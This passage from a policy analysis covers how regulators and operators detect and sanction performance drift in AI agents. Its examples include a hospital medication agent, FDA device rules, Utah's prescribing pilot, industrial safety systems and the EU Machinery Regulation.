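Punishment is harder to justify, and the best argument for it is practical. Outsiders can rarely prove what a firm knew or could have done, so a rule requiring proof of fault would let many careless firms escape. A firm that had to pay for every decline in its agent's behaviour would also have a reason to find precautions that no regulator had thought of. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that unpredictability is no excuse, because after so many published incidents a firm that deploys an agent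 should expect it to do something unintended, even if nobody could predict exactly what.

Foreseeability gives firms a duty to take precautions, but a firm that took them has met that duty. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is consistent with this because it concerns the company's choices. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. The court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

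Rules on compensation already give firms a reason to look for better precautions, because a provider may have to pay an injured patient even if it was not careless. Adding a penalty would give firms less reason to monitor their agents, as the earlier figures show. It could also drive useful agents off the market, including some that are still safer than having no agent, as the medication agent was in June.

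Drift without fault therefore calls for restriction, correction and, where someone has been hurt, compensation, but not punishment. Making the provider show its records is a better way to solve the problem of proof. A provider that can produce its tests, alarms and notices should not be penalised for the drift. If it kept no such records, the authority can penalise it for failing to monitor, without proving what caused the drift. The law for the largest model developers is already close to this, because the Commission can fine them only for intentional or negligent breaches.

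### Sanctions in the medication case

Suppose the inquiry finds that the provider's contract required notice of updates, that it gave none, and that it skipped the test on drug combinations to save €60,000. It did not know about the 4% miss rate, and it handed over its records when the hospital asked. The model supplier had announced the new version. The chief pharmacist never opened the alarm of 20 May. The following measures would be reasonable:

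| Party | Measure | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pharmacists decide before seeing its flags, until a version passes the retest | Containing harm |
| Provider | Correct the agent at every hospital that uses it; compensate the injured patient if the update caused the miss; pay a penalty | All four |
| Model supplier | None | |
| Hospital | Send alarms to two people and keep staff available to respond | Containing harm |
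| Chief pharmacist | A formal warning, and another person takes over as the agent's owner | Blame and containing harm |
| Ward pharmacists | None | |

The size of the provider's penalty depends on how likely its customers were to notice the update. This hospital was unusually careful, but if most customers ran no tests of their own, the chance of detection might have been 20%, and the penalty would have to exceed €60,000/0.2, or €300,000. The provider should get no discount for disclosure, because the hospital found the problem first. If the provider had run the test, seen the 4% and said nothing, the penalty would need to be several times larger.

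A fine on the hospital would take money from patient care and do less to prevent another ignored alarm than the order to change its procedure. The warning to the chief pharmacist is fair only if the alarm arrived in a form a busy person would recognise. If it was the fortieth automatic email of the day, the managers who set up the system should be held responsible instead.

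## Healthcare decision support

In the United States, the medication agent's provider could probably sell it without a regulator's permission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, and Congress has excluded much of the software that advises health professionals. An FDA authorisation to sell a device is a certification that the agency can later withdraw, but many of the tools hospitals use have never had one.

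### Which software counts as a device

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains four conditions, taken from a 2016 statute, that software must meet to stay outside device regulation:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
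- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that uses a patient's record to list treatment options for asthma can meet all four criteria for software that is not a medical device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, cannot meet them all because it points to a specific diagnosis and the doctor has too little time to check it. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk kinds.

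The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that some critics accused of adding conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The main change is that, although software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool may now recommend one particular antibiotic. The change can also apply to a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not to one that predicts an event within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did not ask for public comment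 first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The FDA lists drug interaction warnings among the functions that can stay outside regulation. The medication agent would therefore probably not be a medical device in the US, provided that each flag showed the pharmacist which interaction the agent had found and the source of the evidence. It would probably be classed as a medical device in Europe.

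However, the fourth condition does little to make this agent safe, because a pharmacist can review the basis for a flag but has nothing to review when the agent misses a combination. The FDA recognises that people who over-rely on software may fail to act because it did not prompt them.

### Tools with no authorisation to lose

If the medication agent is not a device, the FDA has no authorisation to withdraw, and the provider has no duty under device law to report malfunctions or to seek permission for a new model. The hospital would depend on its own January certificate and its contract. It could still restrict the agent on the day of an alarm, and an injured patient could still sue. But the restriction would protect only that hospital's patients, and other hospitals that received the same update might never hear about it.

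The government can bring a type of software back under regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first give notice and allow time for comments, so this power is better suited to a persistent problem than to an emergency.

A change in behaviour could also turn an excluded tool into a device. Suppose an update led the medication agent to tell doctors to give an antidote for an overdose. The FDA lists software that does this for the heart drug digoxin as a device. The provider could object that it never intended the new function, since the statute bases the exclusion on what software is intended to do. That defence would be much weaker if the provider knew about the behaviour and left it in place.

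Tools that give a single recommendation are in a less secure legal position than drug-interaction warnings. The law still classes them as devices, so the FDA could start enforcing device rules against them by changing its policy.

### Predetermined change control plans

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer (the provider, in the terms used so far) generally has to make a new submission to change a device. Since 2022 the law has exempted changes that the manufacturer described in advance in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA reviewed along with the device.

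The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them. The impact assessment compares their benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025.

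If the medication agent were a device, the description might cover replacing the foundation model with a newer version from the same supplier. The protocol could use the hospital's rule for returning the agent to service, which requires the whole 95% interval for the miss rate to be below 3%. The impact assessment might consider the risk that a new model would miss fewer combinations overall but more among patients with kidney disease.

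An update with a 4% miss rate would fail this protocol, so the manufacturer could not install it under the plan, even though the plan allowed for new models. The manufacturer would have to correct the update or ask the FDA to authorise the changed device. A change the plan did not describe, such as a tool for altering prescriptions, would also need a new submission unless it was too minor to affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that went ahead without a required authorisation would break the law, and the FDA could act before anyone was hurt.

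*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*, which found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers looked for four elements, counting notice to users separately, and 72% of the plans reported all four. Of the plans that covered notice, 70% used changes to labels or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital could easily overlook a revised instruction manual, so it should ask for direct notice in its contract.

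The low figure does not mean that the other 751 devices have changed unlawfully, because some manufacturers may never update their models and others may make a new submission each time. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes, so it would not help with every decline in performance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) finds a similar gap in the FDA's quality rules. After a device's release, a design change triggers new verification, but performance can drift without a design change.

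### Recalls as a measure of drift

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. By the end of that period, 43 of them (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

Manufacturers had reported a clinical study of performance for 505 of the devices, and 2.6% of these were recalled. The rate was 7.8% for the 218 devices without a study and 7.2% for the 180 with no information either way. This difference does not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the devices differed in other ways. For example, devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After allowing for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing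 information multiplied the risk of recall by 1.39, but the 95% interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, includes the possibility of no effect.

Recalls are a poor measure of drift. Manufacturers also recall devices for faults that were present from the first day, and for problems with packaging, labels or overheating. Ren and colleagues tabulate 20 categories of problem, none of which is a decline in performance over time. Drift could have caused some of the problems in any of the three most common categories among recalled devices, which were use that departed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), software problems (11) and incorrect or unexpected output (10).

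A recall also depends on somebody noticing a problem. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no matching report or safety notice in the American and European databases they searched, so those databases don't show what caused the recalls. The median of 458 days covers only recalled devices. If a device began to drift in its second month and nobody noticed for ten years, the study would count it as never recalled.

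### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Recall data also leave out tools that the FDA never authorised. One was a sepsis alert from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. It calculated a risk score from each patient's record and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold. The alert had been developed on patients from before the pandemic, but in early 2020 hospitals began admitting many patients whose fevers came from COVID-19.

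Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The daily number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, so staff who were already under great pressure had about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient to deal with. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The alert counts don't show how many were false.

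The University of Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to the hospital's committee on clinical AI. The committee could act without proving that Epic had done anything wrong or waiting for a regulator.

Turning the alerts off probably did patients little harm. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the same model on Michigan patients from before the pandemic. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital that had measured this before relying on the model would have had a baseline for judging the change in 2020, and might have decided not to use the model.

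Under the 2026 guidance, a sepsis alarm is a device, so its manufacturer needs authorisation and must report serious malfunctions. But a change in the patients it monitors would not require a new submission.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA is considering closer monitoring for devices built on generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. The Congressional Research Service found no such device that the agency had authorised by June 2026, although Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to UpDoc, a narrow tool supervised by clinicians that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

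The FDA published a discussion paper on 18 August with 26 questions for the public, but the paper has no legal force. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas would require new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal guidance could be months or years away. The FDA first proposed change control plans for AI in 2019 and did not finish its guidance on them until December 2024.

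The paper would grade a device's risk on two axes. The first is what the device does, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) compares prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The stroke treatment is riskier, even if the software acts alone in both cases.

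Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the agency's concern that a device may begin a conversation with general information and shift towards instructions. A manufacturer that tested only single answers would not find this shift. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive.

Before selling a device, the manufacturer would test the finished product on a defined set of abilities and confirm the results in clinical conditions. After changing the model, prompt or safeguards, it would repeat the tests and compare the new results with the original ones. It might also repeat the tests at regular intervals, ask independent clinicians to review samples of real cases, and monitor for declining performance.

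Repeating the tests would probably have exposed the medication agent's update. It would not have exposed the trouble with the sepsis alert, because the test cases stay the same when the patients change. Clinicians reviewing real cases would have had a better chance of finding that problem.

### Updates to other companies' models

The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect and assess changes that an outside developer makes to a foundation model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible controls on changes, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to prior FDA authorisation. Prior authorisation works only if the manufacturer can keep the old model running while it waits. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the change will reach patients before the manufacturer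 can apply for authorisation. The FDA could deal with this by authorising a device for high-risk uses only if its manufacturer has a contractual right to a fixed version of the model.

Under another proposal, a foundation-model developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential master file on its model. The file might include the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

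Master files could save reviewers from asking several manufacturers for the same information, but they would help hospitals less. A hospital could not enforce a promise to announce updates if that promise appeared only in a confidential file. Innolitics reports that the FDA, in its question about the files, also acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

The paper discusses whether AI agents need extra tests and oversight. Tests could check whether an agent plans within safe limits, recognises when a tool has failed, and waits for a person before doing something irreversible. Many hospital agents, such as those that draft notes or coordinate appointments, would be outside the FDA's remit. An agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action could be within it.

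### Disagreements over the proposals

Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The most important issue for patients is whether the agency should accept weaker evidence before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics favours the exchange. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells its services to device manufacturers, which would save money under such a rule, but its argument holds for the medication agent, whose test in January did not protect patients in June. Lenz is more doubtful. The FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices in principle but has been reluctant to make them in practice, and it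 may need new powers to enforce the monitoring. Congress has asked the agency to report on whether it needs more authority over devices already in use.

Accepting weaker evidence at authorisation in exchange for later monitoring would be reasonable only if the authorisation specified which monitoring results would lead to restrictions on the device. Otherwise patients would bear the risk of the weaker evidence at the start, and then the risk of a slow argument over how to respond to a bad result.

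The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts the two axes as a guide to how much evidence a manufacturer should provide, but opposes using them as a new classification system that would determine how a device reaches the market. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise grade similar devices differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage firms to design around them, as with the EU's threshold for substantial modification.

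The FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment, so a tool that prepares a patient for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a dose today. That comparison is right, but the second tool would be riskier still if no professional saw its advice first.

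The agency also compares its tests to how doctors qualify, through examinations followed by supervised practice. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks, because "competency" suggests a general ability that the software may not have. Testing specific tasks is better for detecting change. A doctor who passes an examination will usually know the same things a few months later, but an updated model can score higher overall while getting worse at one task.

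### Utah's prescribing pilot

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. Utah was already letting another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On the FDA's axes, Nolla's system would eventually act almost alone, but the short list limits how much harm a mistake could do.

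Supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews decisions after they are made. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

These numbers are fairly small for finding rare errors. If the first 100 patients produced no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). After 500 patients without one, the limit would be 0.6%. Both figures assume the system stays the same. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient, a physician would check only a sample of the new model's prescriptions. If the sample were 20 prescriptions a week and the new model made a serious error in 2% of cases, the sample would contain no serious error in about two weeks out of three.

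A pilot that loosens supervision as patient numbers grow should therefore also have rules for tightening it. The system should return to the first stage for another 100 patients whenever it gets a new model or a treatment is added to its list. It should also return to the first stage after a single serious error, such as prescribing a medicine to which the patient has a recorded allergy, and stay there until the company has explained and corrected the error. If minor errors become more common in the weekly sample, physicians could go back to reviewing every decision after it is made. If nobody carries out the weekly review, the system should stop prescribing until somebody does.

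The state should write these rules into its approval, because the company saves money whenever supervision loosens. State approval does not exempt a medical device from federal law, so the FDA could still intervene if the system met the legal definition of a medical device.

### Duties and sanctions

In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians should share the work of monitoring. The division should depend on what each can observe. If the medication agent processes about 50 dangerous drug combinations a day at one hospital, that hospital would need more than a week to detect a doubled miss rate, even if its pharmacists checked every prescription. Across 100 hospitals of the same size, the agent would process about 5,000 a day, and the manufacturer could probably detect the same change within a day if pharmacists established the right answers for a tenth of them.

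If a tool starts making more errors at one hospital, for example after the hospital opens a ward for elderly patients, the average error rate across 100 hospitals would barely change. Each hospital therefore has to test the tool on its own patients. Clinicians seldom see an error rate, but they can report strange answers.

The table shows a reasonable division of duties, some of which the law already requires for devices, and the main sanctions available in the United States.

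| Party | Duties | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Test every change before release; keep the old version; monitor results across hospitals; tell all customers about a decline; report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions if the tool is a device | For a device: a warning letter, a recall order, loss of authorisation, seizure of products, fines or prosecution. For any tool: contractual penalties and damages |
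| Hospital | Test the tool on its own patients; name someone who can switch it off; give staff time to check its output; report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | Damages for negligence; conditions on its licence or accreditation; in extreme cases, loss of Medicare payments |
| Clinician | Use independent judgement; question odd output; report suspected errors; follow any restriction on the tool | Retraining or restricted duties; a reprimand, suspension or loss of licence; damages for malpractice |

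The most severe sanctions are seldom suitable when an agent's behaviour has drifted. The FDA can order a recall only if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and most recalls are voluntary. Losing Medicare payments could close a hospital, which would harm far more patients than one ignored alarm. Regulators would do better to order the hospital to correct its procedures and set a date for checking them.

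A licensing board has good reason to discipline a doctor who approves prescriptions without reading them or keeps using a tool after the hospital has suspended it, but little reason to discipline one who, like the ward pharmacists, had no sign that the tool had changed.

A hospital should have greater duties when the FDA doesn't regulate a tool, because no agency has reviewed the evidence behind it. Before buying the tool, the hospital should ask for the test results a regulator would have wanted. It should also refuse any contract that stops it from telling other hospitals about a fault, since they may have no other way to find out.

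## Industrial control

A pharmacist can often catch a drug-interaction tool's mistake before it reaches a patient. In a chemical plant, software may move a valve directly, and an operator may have only seconds to react. Engineers have long dealt with this by using one system to run the plant and a separate one to shut it down.

### The controller and the safety system

In a hypothetical plant, a reactor makes a solvent at about 160°C and could burst at 210°C. A control system adjusts valves to hold the temperature. An AI agent chooses the target temperature and flow rates that give the most solvent for the least energy. A safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, cuts off the feed and turns on full cooling if the reactor reaches 190°C. The agent has no credential for the safety system and cannot change that limit.

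*Understanding Safety Life Cycles* defines such protection systems by their specific purpose of preventing a hazardous event or reducing its effects. They need to be independent of the control system because otherwise one fault could both cause the danger and disable the protection. If both systems relied on one thermometer that read too low, the controller would overheat the reactor and the safety system would do nothing.

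*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, describes where plants use AI. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Plants typically run predictive models close to the machinery, to look for early signs of faults or recommend maintenance. They typically run large language models in the business network, on data exported from the plant. The division isn't absolute, since some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that help keep equipment in a safe state.

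The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. These models can invent plausible readings, and their reasoning is hard to audit. AI systems may also respond too slowly for the equipment they control.

An agent that is kept out of the safety system can still affect safety. Suppose the agent drifts towards hotter settings because they produce more solvent. Managers see output rise, while the reactor comes closer to 190°C. Suppose also that the safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If it has to act once in ten years, as it normally does, the plant can expect a burst reactor about once in 10,000 years. If the hotter settings make it act every year, the plant can expect one about once in 1,000 years, although nobody has changed the safety system.

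The number of emergency shutdowns is therefore a useful measure of drift. If shutdowns average one in ten years, two or more would occur by chance in a given year less than 0.5% of the time. Readings above 180°C would be more common and give an earlier warning. The plant can also set the control system to reject any target above 170°C, whatever the agent requests.

### Modifications under IEC 61508

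IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It gives each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. For a function that works continuously or has to act often, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For one that seldom has to act, like the reactor's shutdown, it limits the chance that the function fails when needed.

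The standard requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies safety software. exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis* explains that the analysis should describe the problem and its root cause, the solution, and the solution's effects on connected functions. It should also identify the earliest stage of the system's lifecycle that the change affects. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* explains that if the change could affect safety, work returns to that stage and proceeds from there. A competent person or team writes the analysis, and someone equally competent but independent has to approve it.

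If a plant's shutdown temperature were raised from 190°C to 195°C, engineers would have to return to the hazard analysis and recalculate whether the cooling could still act in time. Replacing a broken sensor with an identical one would probably require only an installation check and a test. The AI Act's test for substantial modification establishes whether a system needs a new assessment, whereas an impact analysis also shows where the new work should start.

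The procedure suits AI models less well. An engineer can usually trace which functions depend on a changed line of conventional code. Retraining a model can alter all its internal values at once, so there may be no unaffected part to exempt from testing. Drift is also a problem, as it is under the AI Act, because nobody proposes it. The plant could address this by treating an unexplained rise in shutdowns or high readings as a proposed modification, with the same analysis and independent approval.

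### Why observation cannot prove a very low failure rate

The hospital could certify its medication agent by watching how it performed, because 2,000 test cases were enough to measure a 2% miss rate. Safety functions have to fail far less often than that. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that a device has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If it observes no failures at all, and failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the hours of operation it needs are

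T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The formula gives the running time T after which a device that fails at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of having had no failures. For a rate of one failure per million hours, T is about three million hours, or 342 years of one device running continuously. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The table applies the formula to the upper limit for each integrity level, for functions that work continuously or act often.

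| Integrity level | Dangerous failures must be fewer than | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 |

A manufacturer with 1,000 devices in use could collect three million operating hours in 125 days. All the devices would have to run the same software in similar conditions, and someone would have to notice every dangerous failure. Noticing every failure is difficult because a protective device that has stopped working looks normal until it has to act.

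The record also starts again whenever the software changes. If the manufacturer updated all 1,000 devices every month, each version would run for about 730,000 hours in total before it was replaced. Even with no failures, the manufacturer could show only that the failure rate was below about four per million hours, which is enough for level 1 but not for level 2.

Observation is just as poor at detecting a decline. A single device that meets the limit of one failure in a million hours has a 99% chance of running for a year without a failure. If its failure rate rose tenfold, it would still have a 92% chance. A year without incidents would therefore give a plant manager almost no evidence that the device still worked as certified.

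Engineers rely mainly on evidence about the safety system's design. They keep the logic simple enough to check, duplicate important parts, use components with known failure rates and test the equipment regularly. A large AI model offers little evidence of this kind, which is the strongest reason for keeping it out of the safety system.

Functions that seldom have to act are easier to test, because a tester can create the emergency. By the same arithmetic, about 3,000 successes in a row show that a function fails less than 0.1% of the time. A simulator could run 3,000 reactor-overheating scenarios quickly. But the result would hold only for emergencies like the simulated ones, and a real accident may begin with a combination of faults that nobody thought to include.

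For an agent like the one at the solvent plant, certification should therefore focus on the limits on what the agent can do. An assessor can check that the agent has no access to the safety system, that the control system rejects targets above 170°C, and that the shutdown works with the agent disconnected. The assessor then needs to rely on observed behaviour only for claims that can be measured in a reasonable time, such as how often the reactor exceeds 180°C.

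### Safe states and falling back from AI

Before restricting an agent, a plant's operators have to know what will happen to the equipment. A machine is in a safe state if it will not cause harm when nobody does anything more. For the reactor, this means closed feed valves and full cooling, and designers commonly use springs that move the valves into position if the power fails. A crane holding a load needs a brake that grips without power. The ventilation fans in a road tunnel may have to keep running during a fire, so switching them off could kill people. An aircraft in flight has no safe state in which it can stop.

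The graduated restrictions described earlier can work in a plant if each one leads to a state that engineers have already tested. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and updating existing safety procedures to include ways to bypass the AI. After two readings above 180°C in a week, the solvent plant might return its reactor to a fixed target of 160°C. It would lose some output but would not have to shut down.

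Falling back to manual control is safe only if the staff can still run the plant without AI, and the agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to do so. The plant could run without the agent for one day a month, which would keep the operators in practice and provide a regular comparison between the agent and the conventional controller.

The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. That is practical for an agent that proposes a new target every hour, but not for one that adjusts a valve several times a second. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so fast decisions need automatic limits instead.

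Several of the recommendations would help an investigator. Plants should log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Vendors should tell customers about any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This is broader than the usual duty to report security flaws, and it would cover a decline in accuracy that no attacker caused. The plant's operator should also control when AI features are switched on or off.

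The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The assessment lists only one risk, that the plant might replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, which is failing to predict a breakdown. If the system gradually began to miss more failures, maintenance costs could fall at first, and downtime would rise only after generators had broken down. The plant should record missed failures separately, as the hospital did with missed drug combinations.

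All of this guidance is voluntary, so a plant operator faces no penalty just for ignoring it. A court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation mainly covers equipment with powered moving parts, so it would apply to a factory robot but not to a whole chemical process.

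A packing robot might stop when its camera detects a person nearby. If the detection relies on a machine-learning model with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an independent notified body in the assessment. The manufacturer of a conventional person-detection device can assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

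The Regulation does not make clear whether a model counts as self-evolving if it stops learning before it goes on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that most machine-learning components will probably be covered, because their behaviour evolved during training. This is not an official interpretation, and Intertek stands to gain from a rule that requires more assessments. The narrower reading fits ordinary language, since a frozen model does not evolve by itself. There is a good safety argument for the broader reading, because a frozen model's errors are as hard to predict as those of a model that is still learning. A manufacturer that adopts the narrower reading risks having to repeat its assessment if regulators disagree.

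Machines may keep learning, but only within limits. The manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and must always be correctable. The design must also prevent the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The packing robot could therefore learn to stack boxes faster, but not to let people come closer before it stops.

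The Regulation treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, except private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use. The modifier must carry out the appropriate conformity assessment and take sole responsibility for declaring that the machine complies. If the change affects only one machine in a production line, these duties cover only that machine.

The definition of a substantial modification is narrower than the AI Act's. The change must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

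Suppose the factory retrains the robot's camera on pictures of its own staff, and the camera then misses more people. If the factory has to add a light barrier and connect it to the safety controls, the factory becomes the manufacturer. If restoring the old model would solve the problem, the factory could argue that the change never required a new protective device. Until someone acted, workers would face the same risk in both cases. The original manufacturer may also have to explain why its design allowed the factory to retrain a safety function.

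This narrower test matters more now that the Digital Omnibus on AI has removed machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, including the one on substantial modifications. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as accuracy, logging, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's modification rule is not among the provisions the Commission must reflect. The Commission could usefully clarify that a software change can be substantial even if the best remedy is to reverse it.

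The Omnibus did not postpone the Machinery Regulation itself. A note to the Northern Ireland Assembly, written after the amendment, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date.

The requirements on records suit the problem of changed behaviour well. A machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at any time and must collect evidence of changes to it. A log must record each version of the safety software for five years after it is uploaded. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be available for one year. An investigator who arrived 14 months after an injury could find out which version was running but not why it failed to stop the robot. The Regulation also limits the purpose of both sets of records to demonstrating compliance to an authority that requests them, so an injured worker might struggle to get them. Manufacturers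 should keep decision data for longer after any accident.

IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives want to delay the rules on software evidence and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin. They argue that the technical standard is late. If granted, the delay would leave the first machines sold under the new rules without the records needed to show how their software had changed.

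When a machine no longer complies, a notified body that monitors the manufacturer's quality system must require a correction and, if necessary, suspend or withdraw its approval. It must also offer an appeals procedure. National authorities have much the same powers as under the AI Act, including the power to act against a machine that complies but is dangerous. The Regulation lets member states set the size of penalties and allows criminal penalties for serious breaches, so the same breach could cost a firm much more in one country than in another.

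### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is an example of a control function that gained more authority than its original safety assessment covered. MCAS was conventional software rather than AI, and Boeing's engineers changed its behaviour deliberately while developing the 737 MAX.

MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first intended it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, and an early safety assessment considered that version. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The final version also relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

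Some staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, knew about the expansion of MCAS. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know, because two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled it, as Boeing later admitted. Pilots' manuals and training therefore left MCAS out. A plant that gives an AI agent wider powers should repeat the hazard analysis and send the same description of the change to everyone whose approval depended on the old description.

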